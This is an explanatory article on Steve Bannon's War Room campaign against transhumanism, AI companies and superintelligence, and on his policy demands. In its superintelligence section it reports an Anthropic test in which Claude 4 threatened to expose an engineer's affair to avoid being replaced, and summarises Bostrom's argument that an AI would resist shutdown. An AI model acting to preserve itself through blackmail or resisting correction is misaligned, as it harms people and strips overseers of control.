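# Steve Bannon's War Room campaign against Big Tech, AI and transhumanism

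## What is War Room, and why does it campaign against transhumanism?

Steve Bannon is an American political strategist and broadcaster. He was chief executive of Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign and then White House chief strategist from January to August 2017, when Trump fired him. He has hosted War Room, a daily political talk show, since October 2019. Since early 2021 he has used it to campaign against transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond the biological limits of the human body and mind. The campaign now also targets the companies that build advanced AI.

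Bannon is a populist who sets working people against a permanent governing class. He came to politics late, after serving in the navy, working as an investment banker at Goldman Sachs and financing films. He ran the right-wing website Breitbart News before joining Trump. In 2024 he served four months in prison for defying a subpoena from the congressional committee investigating the January 6, 2021 attack on the Capitol. The next year he pleaded guilty in New York to fraud over a fundraising drive for a border wall.

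### The show, its audience and its bans

Bannon records War Room in a basement near the Capitol, for four hours each weekday and two on Saturday. The network Real America's Voice carries the video version. The ranking site Podcharts regularly ranks the show among the top ten political podcasts in the United States, and War Room's own website ranks it first in the world. By late August 2026 the site was posting four episodes each weekday, and the main series had passed episode 5,600. Researchers at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, concluded in February 2023 that the show was a leading source of false, misleading and unsubstantiated statements among political podcasts.

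The large platforms dropped the show over threats and election claims before its campaign on technology began. In November 2020 Bannon said on air that he would like to put the heads of Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious-disease official, and Christopher Wray, the FBI director, on pikes outside the White House. Spotify banned the show, and Bannon later said he had spoken metaphorically, according to Mediaite's *‘The Ban Is Lifted!’ Steve Bannon’s Podcast Returns to Spotify*. YouTube removed his channel on January 8, 2021, hours after a guest, Rudy Giuliani, blamed Democrats for the attack on the Capitol. Fortune (2021) described this as the channel's third and final strike, and mentioned the remark about Fauci and Wray and repeated claims of voter fraud.

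Apple Podcasts and the video site Rumble kept carrying the show. Spotify restored it in June 2025, calling its absence of almost five years a "temporary suspension". That September, YouTube's parent company, Alphabet, told Congress that it would let some banned creators return, and The Express Tribune (2025) listed Bannon among them. YouTube then announced a pilot scheme under which such creators may ask for a new channel. In August 2026 the War Room site was still streaming its video from Rumble.

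### How transhumanism came onto the show

The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" in the mid-twentieth century, describing it in a 1957 essay as "man remaining man, but transcending himself" (quoted in Academy of Ideas' *The Darkside of AI*, 2025). Supporters today hope to achieve this through gene editing, brain implants and medicine that slows ageing. Many also expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as a capable person. Superintelligence would go further than AGI, greatly outperforming all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Bannon signed a public statement against building it in October 2025.

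Bannon's early broadcasts on transhumanism started from *Homo Deus*, in which the historian Yuval Noah Harari considers what people might do with the power to overcome disease, ageing and death. Bannon told his audience that everyone should get the book. *Steve Bannon's latest crackpot theory*, by Media Matters, a progressive group that monitors conservative broadcasting, records a series of segments between February 18 and 26, 2021, about six weeks after YouTube's ban. On February 26 Bannon called transhumanism "a religion of the technocratic elite" and said this elite wanted eternal life because they were atheists and materialists. He predicted that transhumanism would fail as communism had, and said Trump's supporters were unknowingly paying for transhumanist research.

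Andrew Torba, a guest in the same run, ran Gab, a social network that competes with the big platforms. He said Silicon Valley's elite wanted to put chips in people's brains and would turn them into "digital serfs". On February 20, he and Bannon urged listeners to leave mainstream economic and cultural institutions and build a Christian economy. The timing suggests that Bannon's quarrel with the platforms and his interest in transhumanism reinforced each other, though his transhumanism editor, Joe Allen, says that interest is much older.

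Media Matters objects that Bannon presented Harari's speculation as settled fact, and Harari's own words support the objection. In the passages that Academy of Ideas reproduces, he describes the beliefs of a school of thought he calls "techno-humanism", and he warns that a police state monitoring bodies and brains could follow "if we are not careful". Bannon presented this conditional argument as a plan already in motion, and on February 24 he promised to show viewers how it connected to the origin of the coronavirus. His claim that experiments were under way was better supported. Companies were putting implants into human brains, but in patients with paralysis and other illnesses, not in an elite seeking eternal life.

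Bannon then hired Allen as a specialist. Allen had spent about fifteen years as a rigger, hanging equipment above concert stages, and held a master's degree from Boston University, where he studied religion in light of cognitive science and human evolution. In an interview with the podcast Hearts of Oak (2023), recorded that September, he said that Bannon had noticed his articles in The Federalist, a conservative magazine, and hired him almost immediately after a first appearance. He had held the job for two and a half years by then, so he was hired in about March 2021. Allen admitted that even some War Room listeners found the topic abstract and remote.

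Allen's argument explains how transhumanism fits on a show that spends most of its time on immigration and elections. He describes the twentieth century as an invasion of every border: between nations, religions, races and sexes, and around the body. He sees the border between humans and machines as the last to go, so he argues that a conservative who wants to preserve a country or a church should want to preserve *Homo sapiens* too. This will persuade only people who already regard the other changes as losses, and they make up much of Bannon's audience.

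### The argument of *Dark Aeon*

Skyhorse and War Room jointly published Allen's book in the United States in late summer 2023, with a foreword by Bannon. Its title refers both to an age and to the aeons, the divine beings of ancient Gnostic religion.

*Dark Aeon* (Allen, 2023) defines transhumanism as "the great merger of humankind with the Machine". Allen counts billions of smartphone users as the present stage of this merger and expects direct links between brains and AI later. His definition is far broader than the one transhumanists use. The ordinary meaning covers only people who want to change human nature, but under Allen's definition a person can take part in transhumanism by owning a phone, without having heard of the idea. The book's warnings about daily life depend on this broad definition, though its accusations against particular billionaires require the narrow one.

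Allen then compares transhumanism to a religion. He argues that science is its story about the world, calculation its way of living and technology its means of salvation, and that it gives a machine the devotion believers owe to God. A 2023 essay in Chronicles, a conservative magazine that has published Allen, makes the same case by comparing transhumanists with the Gnostics. The Gnostics believed that an ignorant lesser god had made the material world, and they sought to free the spirit from it through inward knowledge. According to the essay, transhumanists also find the world badly made, but they blame blind evolution and want to rebuild matter until it provides what religion promised: an end to death and a mind greater than ours.

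The essay therefore treats genetic engineering, implants and AI as parts of one project. It cites fertility clinics that test embryos and a company, Genomic Prediction, that screens them for low intelligence. It also reports that about 160,000 devices were already stimulating patients' brains to treat conditions such as Parkinson's tremors, and that more than fifty people had received interfaces that let them type or move a robotic arm by thought. Allen accepts that such devices do good, but he worries about the step "from healing to enhancement", since Elon Musk of the implant company Neuralink and Tom Oxley of its rival Synchron have both said they eventually want to serve healthy customers.

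Allen argues that AI will pressure people to take that step. If machines overtake people, he reasons, people will have to merge with them to keep up, and the machines will belong to a handful of inventors and owners. He thinks this could happen without a law requiring implants, because once work and trade depend on a technology, refusing it means dropping out of society. His everyday examples are digital payments and identity checks. A secular reader could accept this part of the argument, since it does not depend on the religious part.

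Allen is more careful than Bannon was in 2021. He told Hearts of Oak that he saw no conspiracy, because there are too many parties and they compete too hard. If the World Economic Forum vanished, he said, the work would go on in Silicon Valley, and if both vanished, it would go on in China. In the book he calls himself "more agnostic than true believer" about whether the grandest schemes will succeed, and adds that one success among a thousand failures would matter. That is a reasonable way to think about a large risk, but it doesn't help readers judge which of the thousand schemes deserves attention. His remedies are personal and include faith, a readiness to refuse, and a "55-Point Plan to Stay Human" in the appendix.

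Humanity+, the main transhumanist association, responded to Allen by holding an online debate on October 15, 2023 between him and three of its thinkers, Natasha Vita-More, Max More and Nell Watson. The announcement, Humanity Plus' *Philosophy* (2023), argues that transhumanism is humanitarian at its core and grew out of the Renaissance, the Enlightenment and the academic study of the future. It adds that people have always used tools to overcome their limits, and that they can find a tool useful without worshipping it.

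The reply fairly corrects the claim that the movement as a whole is a religion. It is less convincing about the individuals Allen quotes, such as Mo Gawdat, a former Google executive who said of AI in 2021 that "we're creating God". It also doesn't address who will control the tools, which matters more to a populist audience than whether anyone worships them.

### Musk as the main example

Bannon and Allen applied all this to Musk well before he became Trump's ally. Salvo's *Resist the Technocracy!* describes two War Room broadcasts in which Allen called Musk a "Trojan Tesla" with an army of robots hiding inside. The notice gives no year, but it mentions conferences that spring and a recent article on Klaus Schwab's "Great Narrative", which suggests early 2022. Comic Sands' *Steve Bannon Rants About Elon Musk Putting Chips In People's Brains* reported that Bannon complained on air, before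 the midterm elections that November, that nobody was regulating Neuralink's brain chips.

The charge that Musk wants a merger is accurate. Salvo's *Chipped Hands, Chipped Heads* quotes him telling an audience in Dubai in 2017 that he expected "a closer merger of biological intelligence and digital intelligence". The next year he said Neuralink's long-term aim was symbiosis with AI, which he guessed would take about a decade. He wants this because he thinks people will need the implant to stay relevant beside superintelligence. The product has been modest so far. The first implant let its recipient, Noland Arbaugh, move a cursor with his mind, according to *The Merge*, a LIFE cover story by the journalist Ashlee Vance.

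Many conservatives liked Musk for his stand on free speech and large families, and the Chronicles essay warned them in 2023 that they were bargaining with "the digital devil". Bannon himself has benefited from Musk, who restored his account after buying Twitter. He promotes the show there, as Washington Examiner's *Steve Bannon’s podcast returns to Spotify after five-year ban* notes. Their open break centred on work visas rather than transhumanism. In January 2025, when Bannon called Musk "evil" and was attacking the technology "oligarchs" around Trump, they were arguing over H-1B visas for skilled foreign workers, according to OPB's *Steve Bannon says MAGA populism will win* (2025). Musk supports the visas, and Bannon says they are unfair to workers born in the United States.

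### What Sam Altman wrote about merging

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, offers better evidence on whether AI's builders are transhumanists, because he put his view in writing. He reports in *The Merge*, a short 2017 essay, that most guesses in Silicon Valley put the merger of humans and machines between 2025 and 2075. He thinks it has already started, through phones that direct people's days and feeds that shape their moods. He writes that superhuman AI, genetic enhancement and brain-machine interfaces are all going to happen unless humanity destroys itself first.

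Altman then says he would welcome a merger because two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict. He thinks it is safer for people and machines to become one team whose members care about each other. Otherwise, he expects humans to serve as the "biological bootloader" (a bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over control) for digital intelligence and then fade away. He calls a merger "probably our best-case scenario" and says it could mean electrodes in the brain or merely a close friendship with a chatbot. His one practical request is that the whole world take the matter seriously and begin to coordinate.

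Allen describes the merger in much the same way, also treating the smartphone as its beginning and naming the same three technologies. Altman even complains in a footnote that the internet has left him angrier and less able to concentrate. Altman, though, thinks the merger probably cannot be stopped and wants it to go well, while Allen wants people to refuse. Allen has good grounds for calling this transhumanism, but the essay does not propose forcing anyone to merge. Altman has said elsewhere that many people will not want to, and has suggested an "exclusion zone" where they could live without it. Academy of Ideas presents this as a plan to relegate them. The quoted words describe a not very attractive place where people could opt out.

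Altman's later statements are mixed. In June 2025 he wrote that "the merge happens slowly", as TechRadar reported. In January 2026 OpenAI invested in Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface company that Altman co-founded. The funding round raised about $250 million and, according to TechInformed, valued the company at roughly $850 million. Then on May 1, 2026 Altman wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people", not entities to replace them. In *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, Torres (2026) contrasts that assurance with OpenAI's definition of AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

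Émile Torres, a philosopher writing in the left-wing magazine The Nation, argues that a rich few will merge with AI and leave everyone else behind, which is nearly the same charge as Allen's without the theology. Torres also overstates it, claiming that Altman himself describes humanity's enslavement and elimination as the best case, when the best case in Altman's essay is the single team.

The label, then, fits Altman and Musk. Torres extends it to nearly everyone in Silicon Valley, and Allen, citing former employees, extends it to much of Google. Both claims rest mainly on statements by founders, executives and well-known futurists, which are poor evidence of what the thousands of engineers who build these systems believe.

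## What does Bannon say AI and its makers threaten?

Bannon argues that the AI industry's owners threaten self-government, that their products will take the jobs of the people who elected Trump, and that superintelligence would change human life permanently. These arguments rest on different evidence, and a reader can accept one while rejecting the others. None of them depends on how many of the industry's engineers are transhumanists.

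### The broligarchs and techno-feudalism

Bannon made the argument about power in two interviews around Trump's second inauguration, one with NPR's Steve Inskeep on January 17, 2025, and one with New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, published two weeks later. In both he called the technology billionaires "oligarchs". By the end of the year he was calling them "broligarchs", a hostile name for the very rich technology executives who gained political influence around Trump's second term.

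Bannon first questions the loyalty of AI's makers. Douthat had described Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the browser company Netscape and runs the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, as part of a new "tech right". Bannon disagreed. According to Raw Story's *'Disgusting and revolting'*, he called Andreessen and his peers "nothing but a bunch of progressive leftists" and said they had converted between ten and eleven o'clock on election night, when Trump won Pennsylvania. He told NPR that Andreessen, Mark Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos had all "surrendered" after the result.

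Bannon also accuses the big tech companies of seeking their own gain. In an early 2025 interview with The Harvard Salient, a conservative student magazine, he said the Justice Department had let Google, Facebook, Amazon and Twitter become monopolies on the understanding that they would keep America ahead. Now, he said, they wanted people earning $35,000 a year to underwrite their bets on AI and cryptocurrency. His figures are unreliable, since the printed interview gives the bailout for AI first as $500 billion and then as $500 million. The larger sum matches Stargate, a data-centre venture that OpenAI and its partners had announced that January, but as private investment.

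Bannon concludes from this that the oligarchs want techno-feudalism, in which technology owners become lords on whom everyone else depends. "They don't believe in the underlying tenets of self-governance," he said in remarks carried by NPR and OPB. He told Douthat that their business model depended on taking the country back a thousand years.

The economist Yanis Varoufakis gives a more exact version of the idea in his book *Technofeudalism*. According to Livingston in *Bannon Talks Techno-Feudalism*, Varoufakis regards the big platforms as fiefdoms. Their users produce valuable information for nothing each time they click, much as peasants grew crops for a lord, so he calls the platforms' income rent rather than profit. Livingston contrasts this with the view of Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission under Joe Biden and thinks ordinary antitrust law applies to these companies.

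Bannon also makes an antitrust complaint when he says that Google and Amazon have no competitors, a problem that more competition would solve. The charge of techno-feudalism goes further, because more competition might not solve the problem it describes. If a court split Google into three companies, each could still make money from its users' data, and its owners could still have far more political influence than any voter.

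Andreessen's history contradicts part of Bannon's account. Mitchell (2026), in *Inside ‘the Most Brutal Fight in Washington’*, reports that Andreessen gave millions to Trump's 2024 campaign, so he did not convert on election night. In a January 2025 interview with the Hoover Institution, Andreessen described an unspoken "Deal" between Silicon Valley and the Democrats, in which founders built companies, grew rich and gave the money away, and the government and the press admired them in return. He said the Deal began to break down in 2013, when young employees pushed social media companies to police hate speech and misinformation. He still supported Hillary Clinton in 2016.

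Bannon has a better case on motive. Four months before the election, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) announced in *The Little Tech Agenda* that their firm would back politicians who helped technology start-ups, regardless of their party or other views. People who offer support on those terms can withdraw it, and Bannon predicted in December 2025 that the "tech bros" would be the first to desert Trump once the midterm campaign turned ugly. In the same essay, Andreessen and Horowitz also call for more high-skilled immigration, which Bannon opposes.

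Andreessen answers that the government was creating the oligarchy and that he joined Trump to stop it. In excerpts from his own Douthat interview in Mind Matters' *Marc Andreessen on how Silicon Valley culture is changing*, he says senior Biden officials told him at a May 2024 meeting that two or three large companies would run AI under direct government control and that there would be no start-ups. He and Horowitz argue more generally in their essay that dominant companies welcome regulation because they can bear its costs and new rivals cannot, so the usual result is a state-enforced monopoly. If they are right, a populist who demands strict rules for AI may protect the oligarchs he wants to bring down.

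This is a serious argument, but the story behind it is less well supported. Andreessen did not name the officials, and Douthat suggested to him that the Biden administration would have said it aimed to lead the world in AI while regulating it. Andreessen is also not an obvious spokesman for ordinary people, since his firm manages more than $40 billion and he has sat on Facebook's board.

Another problem with the feudal comparison is that users, unlike serfs, can leave. Bannon told The Harvard Salient that although the platforms had banned War Room "everywhere", it was still the second most popular podcast in the country, because "content will find an audience". But he added that a repost from Elon Musk can make someone a star, while people Musk suppresses have a hard time. The comparison fits broadcasters, who need a platform to be heard, better than it fits most of their listeners.

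Bannon has also been inconsistent about how much power the oligarchs hold. He told Inskeep that Trump "broke" them and that Musk had very little power. When Inskeep asked why Musk was dangerous, then, Bannon listed three things he liked about him, including the unlimited money Musk could bring to populist parties in Europe. That answer suggests he objects less to billionaires in politics than to the causes they support. A year later he told Mitchell that the White House technology office was "basically captive" to the broligarchs, which is roughly the possibility Inskeep had raised.

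Bannon's claim that the technology right doubts democracy has some support. In late 2025 Chris Buskirk, an investor and business partner of Donald Trump Jr., defended the idea of an aristocracy that governs the country well so that everyone prospers. Bannon replied on War Room on November 5 that "we're not going to have an aristocracy", according to Media Matters' *Steve Bannon rips Donald Trump Jr.’s business partner for defending the “aristocracy”*. He told his audience that such people thought Trump's supporters were "too dumb" to rule themselves, which was his wording, not Buskirk's. One investor's opinion also doesn't show what the whole industry wants.

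### The jobs of Trump's voters

Bannon has given two accounts of whose jobs AI will destroy. In the first, young office workers lose theirs. He told The Harvard Salient that "it's not the blue-collar jobs going away" but the entry-level administrative and technical jobs that people usually hold in their twenties, which he said would be gone very shortly. On War Room on May 28, 2025, he warned of "mass unemployment, particularly among entry-level people under 30", according to Axios' *MAGA's AI juggling act* (2025). He also predicted that it would be a major issue in the 2028 presidential campaign.

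In November 2025, ABC News reported Bannon saying that AI could "crush the working class" and would make Republicans lose both the 2026 midterms and the 2028 election, according to AlterNet's *Trump’s former chief strategist now warns*. The next month, Axios reported his warning that a "technocratic elite" was building a future that threatened the jobs of much of the MAGA movement.

The activist Charlie Kirk, a Trump ally, had already pointed out the problem with combining these accounts. In May 2025 he agreed that AI would displace a great many workers, but he expected manual workers to be spared. He wrote that the first to lose their jobs would be white-collar workers, who have increasingly voted for Democrats. Bannon can answer part of this objection by counting clerks, receptionists and junior technicians as working people, since many of them voted for Trump. Factory and building workers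 would lose their jobs only if capable robots followed, which is a separate forecast with a less certain date.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (December 2025) said the data backed Bannon's fear, citing job losses in traditional manufacturing during the AI boom. But it attributed those losses to the administration's tariffs, so they do not support a claim about AI.

The best-known forecast that supports Bannon's view comes from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, whom Bannon attacks. Amodei said in a May edition of the same column, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. According to the column, companies would stop opening new positions, then stop replacing people who left, and then hand existing work to AI agents, which are programs that carry out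 whole tasks by themselves. Bannon had made much the same prediction before Amodei's interview, but without giving numbers or explaining how it would happen.

The administration replies that AI will make workers more productive and better paid. Vice President JD Vance addressed the populists that March in *Remarks by the Vice President at the American Dynamism Summit* (2025) and called himself a member of both tribes. He said that many people in the 1970s expected cash machines to replace bank tellers, but the machines made tellers more productive, and more people now work in customer service in finance than before, for better pay. Vance thinks the real damage to workers came from offshoring and cheap immigrant labour, which let companies avoid innovating.

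Fortune (2026) notes that ATMs did not eliminate bank tellers at once, but that teller employment fell sharply over two decades. Vance avoided this decline by counting everyone in financial customer service. The history supports a milder claim than his, that workers had time to move into other jobs.

Time is also central to Amodei's later position. By May 2026 he had become open to applying the Jevons paradox to work. The paradox is named after the nineteenth-century economist who saw that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. Similarly, when AI makes a service cheaper, people may buy so much more of it that employment holds up. Amodei added that AI could cause great disruption because it is moving faster than earlier technologies. Fortune points out that the Jevons effect needs years in which employers can expand and workers retrain. Later that month, Axios' *OpenAI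 and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) reported that the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic still disagreed about whether AI would gut white-collar work or supercharge it.

The early signs fit Bannon's first account better than his second. In the May 2025 column, Axios cited a warning from Aneesh Raman, LinkedIn's chief economic opportunity officer, that AI was breaking "the bottom rungs of the career ladder". Raman's examples were junior software developers, junior paralegals, first-year lawyers and young retail staff whose work chatbots were taking over. Axios also reported that executives were privately discussing whether to pause job listings until they knew if AI could do the work better.

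Bannon made a similar claim to Mitchell in January 2026, saying that AI was "blocking" people in their twenties from administrative, managerial and junior technical work. Amodei's scenario begins the same way. But Raman's warning and the plans the executives were weighing don't show how many jobs AI has removed. By spring 2026 many analysts were accusing chief executives of "AI-washing", or blaming AI for job cuts they would have made anyway. None of Raman's examples come from a factory or a building site. Joe Allen was more cautious than Bannon, his employer, and told Mitchell in the same article that AI could not yet take Americans' jobs, but that drastic losses would follow if its abilities kept improving.

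Wynton Hall of Breitbart News warned on War Room in March 2026 that people use the fear of job losses to promote redistribution. Amodei, for example, followed his forecast by suggesting a "token tax", under which perhaps 3 percent of AI companies' revenue from their models would go to the government to redistribute. Hall's warning does not make the forecast less likely to be true, and it is awkward for Bannon, who already wants higher taxes on the wealthy and lower ones on the working class.

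Vance gave populists another reason to distrust a future of government payments. He told the summit that at a Silicon Valley dinner in 2016 or 2017, he had worried aloud that workers who lost their jobs would also lose their sense of purpose. The head of a multibillion-dollar company answered that "digital, fully immersive gaming" would replace that purpose. Vance was closer to Bannon than to his hosts on this point, since both men think a job gives people more than an income.

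### Superintelligence as a point of no return

In a broadcast that Salon (2025) reported in June, Bannon said AI would bring "the most fundamental radical transformation in all human history". He said the people responsible wanted eternal life, money and power, and that "it must be stopped". He later signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technology, published on October 22, 2025. He argued on air that day that superintelligence would be an irreversible turning point.

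Bannon's premises are that someone may soon build a machine far more capable than people, that nobody could undo the result, and that the people now building it are unfit to make the decision for everyone else. AI safety researchers have long defended the first two. Salon traces the modern discussion to a 1993 paper by the mathematician Vernor Vinge, who predicted that by 2030 people would create an intelligence greater than their own. Such a machine could design a better one, which could then do the same. Vinge compared the change to the rise of human life on Earth, so Bannon's language is no more extreme than his.

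The philosopher Nick Bostrom explained in *Superintelligence* (2014) why a mistake could be permanent. A machine with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off or changing the goal, because either would keep it from succeeding. If it is also better than people at planning and persuasion, it may be able to stop them. Engineers can learn from accidents with most technologies and try again, but the first serious failure with such a machine could leave them unable to do so.

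Some experimental evidence supports the first step. When Anthropic released Claude 4 in May 2025, it disclosed a test in which the model read emails saying that engineers would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair. The testers had arranged the situation to provoke such behaviour, and the model was far from a superintelligence, but the test does show that a system can try to prevent its own replacement without anyone asking it to.

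Bannon's account of the builders' motives is more religious. He repeated to Douthat his 2021 charge that godless technologists are chasing eternal life, and on War Room he called Amodei, Musk and Altman horsemen of the apocalypse. His allegations do not fit everyone he names. In a 2017 essay, Altman gave a different reason for merging with machines, the fear that two dominant species would fight. Allen told Salon that the horsemen were a figure of speech, but he thought Bannon was much more literal in calling transhumanism a blasphemy against the Holy Spirit. Researchers who fear a loss of control over AI do not rely on claims about its builders' faith, because a devout engineer could make the same fatal mistake.

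For religious reasons, Bannon also considers the enhancement of human beings irreversible. He told The Harvard Salient that AI, robotics, gene editing, quantum computing and advanced chips are converging on "enhanced" human beings, and that within five or ten years parents will have to choose whether to enhance their children. He guessed that at least a third of people would accept a chip or a designer baby. Catholics, Muslims and Jews who objected would then see their children lose opportunities. This could happen without any machine escaping control, and many transhumanists would welcome the enhancements if people were free to refuse them. Whether it would be a catastrophe depends on whether one thinks human nature should stay as it is.

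A safety researcher need not care which country leads in AI, because an uncontrollable system would be as dangerous in American hands as in Chinese ones. Bannon, as a nationalist, also cares who would hold the power, and he complained to Douthat that the American monopolies were losing to the Chinese Communist Party.

The economist Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told Salon that many such warnings are in effect marketing, because talk of superintelligence helps AI companies raise money and gain status. On that view, Bannon's warnings help the companies he opposes. They could still be correct, however. Acemoglu also said that human-level AI might arrive sooner than the sixty years he once allowed, and AI has advanced a great deal since he spoke.

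A harder objection to answer is that a permanent change need not be bad. Farming and electricity were practically irreversible, and few people want to give them up. Amodei thinks AI might cure cancer, and Bannon himself said in May 2025 that it "may have tremendous upside for man". Stopping it would therefore do harm, first to sick people. Bannon replies that the possible harm from AI has no limit, so people should review the technology before it spins out of control. That argument works only if the danger is real and a delay would reduce it, and it leaves open how long the delay should last.

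The argument is also in tension with the one about techno-feudalism, because lords have to control the source of their power. If superintelligence escapes everyone's control, the broligarchs will lose along with everyone else, so they have as much reason as Bannon to fear it. If they can control it, the danger is tyranny, and the question becomes who should own it. Bannon warns of both outcomes, which is reasonable while nobody knows which is more likely, but a safeguard against one may not work against the other.

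## What does Bannon want the government to do about AI?

Bannon wants the government to ban the development of superintelligence and to require companies to get its approval before releasing the most capable AI models. He also wants it to break up the largest technology companies and cut China off from American AI. He has made several of these demands by signing documents that advocacy groups organised, so their wording is the best guide to what he has committed to.

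### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published on October 22, 2025, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that "it will be done safely and controllably" and there is also "strong public buy-in".

The ban would apply to development, so a company could not build superintelligence even for use inside its own laboratory. Other AI would stay legal, and the institute accepts in a preamble that AI tools may bring health and prosperity.

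The text does not specify who would judge whether scientists agree, how public support would be measured or what the penalty for breaking the ban would be, so people can read it differently. The AI researcher Stuart Russell, who signed, said it was not a ban "in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Bannon had said of AI a few months earlier that "it must be stopped", and he seems to have hoped for more than safety requirements.

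The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), names the first signatories. They included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and two evangelical leaders, Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim. The institute's website now dates the release March 2026, but it comes from the launch, which Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) covered on October 22.

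Yuval Noah Harari signed too, although Bannon had based his first broadcasts against transhumanism on Harari's book. Daron Acemoglu, who had dismissed much of the talk about superintelligence as marketing, also signed. A sceptic can sign without contradiction, since a ban on something that companies are nowhere near building would barely affect them.

The institute counted more than 15,000 signatures on the day of the launch and almost 65,000 in its October newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. By July 2026 the total was 71,390, including 5,000 from a matching petition by the campaign group Ekō.

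### The launch broadcast and the poll

Bannon covered the launch on War Room the same day, with Joe Allen and Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who is president of the Future of Life Institute. Tegmark told the audience that under 5 percent of Americans wanted a race to superintelligence, and said in the press release that 95 percent did not want one.

His figure comes from a poll that the firm Bryson Gillette ran for the Future of Life Institute between September 29 and October 5, 2025. According to the institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the firm surveyed 2,000 American adults by text message and through an online panel, weighted the sample to match the population, and gave a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points.

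Respondents first read that "superhuman AI" means systems that significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks. They also read that many researchers think it could follow expert-level AI within months or weeks, that supporters expect enormous benefits, and that critics warn of extreme risks.

In the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 5 percent of respondents wanted the technology developed "as quickly as possible". If that is what a race means, Tegmark's figure of less than 5 percent was only slightly too low. But roughly another 11 percent chose development through normal business processes, so about 16 percent were content for companies to go ahead. The pollsters classed a further 16 percent as ambiguous.

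Sixty-four percent of adults opposed going ahead under current conditions, a clear majority but far below 95 percent. They included 30 percent of adults who said superhuman AI should never exist. The rest of that 64 percent, about a third of adults, held the Statement's position that development should wait until somebody has confirmed that the technology is safe and controllable.

The poll also found 73 percent in favour of slow, heavily regulated development and 12 percent opposed to strong regulation. These numbers depend on how the pollsters asked. When they asked about unrestricted development separately, 39 percent of daily AI users and 52 percent of people who work in AI supported it, although the AI workers' favourite option was heavy regulation. Many respondents evidently agreed with contradictory proposals. Bannon also still has to persuade some of his own party, because Republicans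 made up 47 percent of the people who were content for superhuman AI to go ahead.

### Breaking up the companies

In a January 2026 interview titled "Build the AI Wall", Bannon called for breaking up Big Tech and opening up the AI labs. These demands address techno-feudalism more than superintelligence. A breakup would weaken an AI company's owners, but its successors could all keep trying to build superintelligence, and competition might make them work faster.

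Bannon then signed the Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which covers both dangers. It bears the dates of a January meeting in New Orleans, and the institute released it in March. It repeats the call to prohibit superintelligence in almost the same words, with the same two conditions. Its signatories also oppose AI monopolies, government bailouts of AI companies and legal personhood for machines, and they want criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm.

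The preamble also addresses transhumanism, mentioning an "influential fringe" that advocates altering or replacing humanity. The document links to Sam Altman's essay on merging with machines. According to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI*, the American Federation of Teachers and the progressive group Public Citizen signed alongside Bannon and Beck.

Such a broad coalition was possible partly because signatories agree only with "the spirit" of the principles, so Bannon's signature doesn't prove that he supports each one. The Future of Life Institute polled 1,004 likely voters that February and reported that more than eight in ten backed human oversight of AI. Respondents chose between opposing statements, so the poll measured which principle they preferred but not what they would give up for it.

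### Government approval of new models

Two months later Bannon backed a more specific plan. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on May 18 that he and more than 60 other Trump allies had sent the president a letter calling for "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of potentially dangerous frontier models before their release. Frontier models are the most capable AI systems at a given time.

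Humans First, a conservative-led group that campaigns for stronger rules on AI, organised the letter. Bannon had called it "Joe Allen's new group" that April in War Room's *Episode 5289* (2026). Its chair is Amy Kremer, a longtime activist in the conservative Tea Party protest movement. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* also lists Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute among the signatories. Gizmodo's *Steve Bannon Petitions Trump to Review New AI Models Before Their Release* reports that many of them are pastors.

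In a passage in the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models*, the signatories point out that the government strictly controls nuclear materials and certifies aircraft. They want it to take the same care with AI that can help people design bioweapons, break into critical infrastructure or manipulate financial markets.

Testers can look for abilities like these before a model goes on sale, but it is much harder to see how they could address Bannon's older complaint about jobs. A model that passed every safety test could still do a junior paralegal's work, and an official who refused approval for that reason would be basing the decision on the model's economic effects rather than its safety.

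In another Future of Life Institute poll, cited in Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026), 79 percent of Republican voters wanted the government to test AI models before release. The other half of the plan, government approval, is more disputed. Axios found that even administration officials who favoured testing had backed away from approval.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a framework in which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that evaluates AI models, must examine each frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a company could go ahead if the office missed its deadline. The rule's effectiveness would therefore depend on CAISI's staff and tools. Under Bannon's demand for approval, a company would have to wait for permission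 before releasing a model.

### Can he support both a ban and a licensing system?

The letter would let a company build any model but require permission to deploy it, while the Statement would bar the company from building a superintelligence at all. A check before release comes in time if the main danger is a criminal who asks a model for help with a virus, but it may come too late if the danger is a machine that resists its own engineers, because the machine would already be running in the laboratory.

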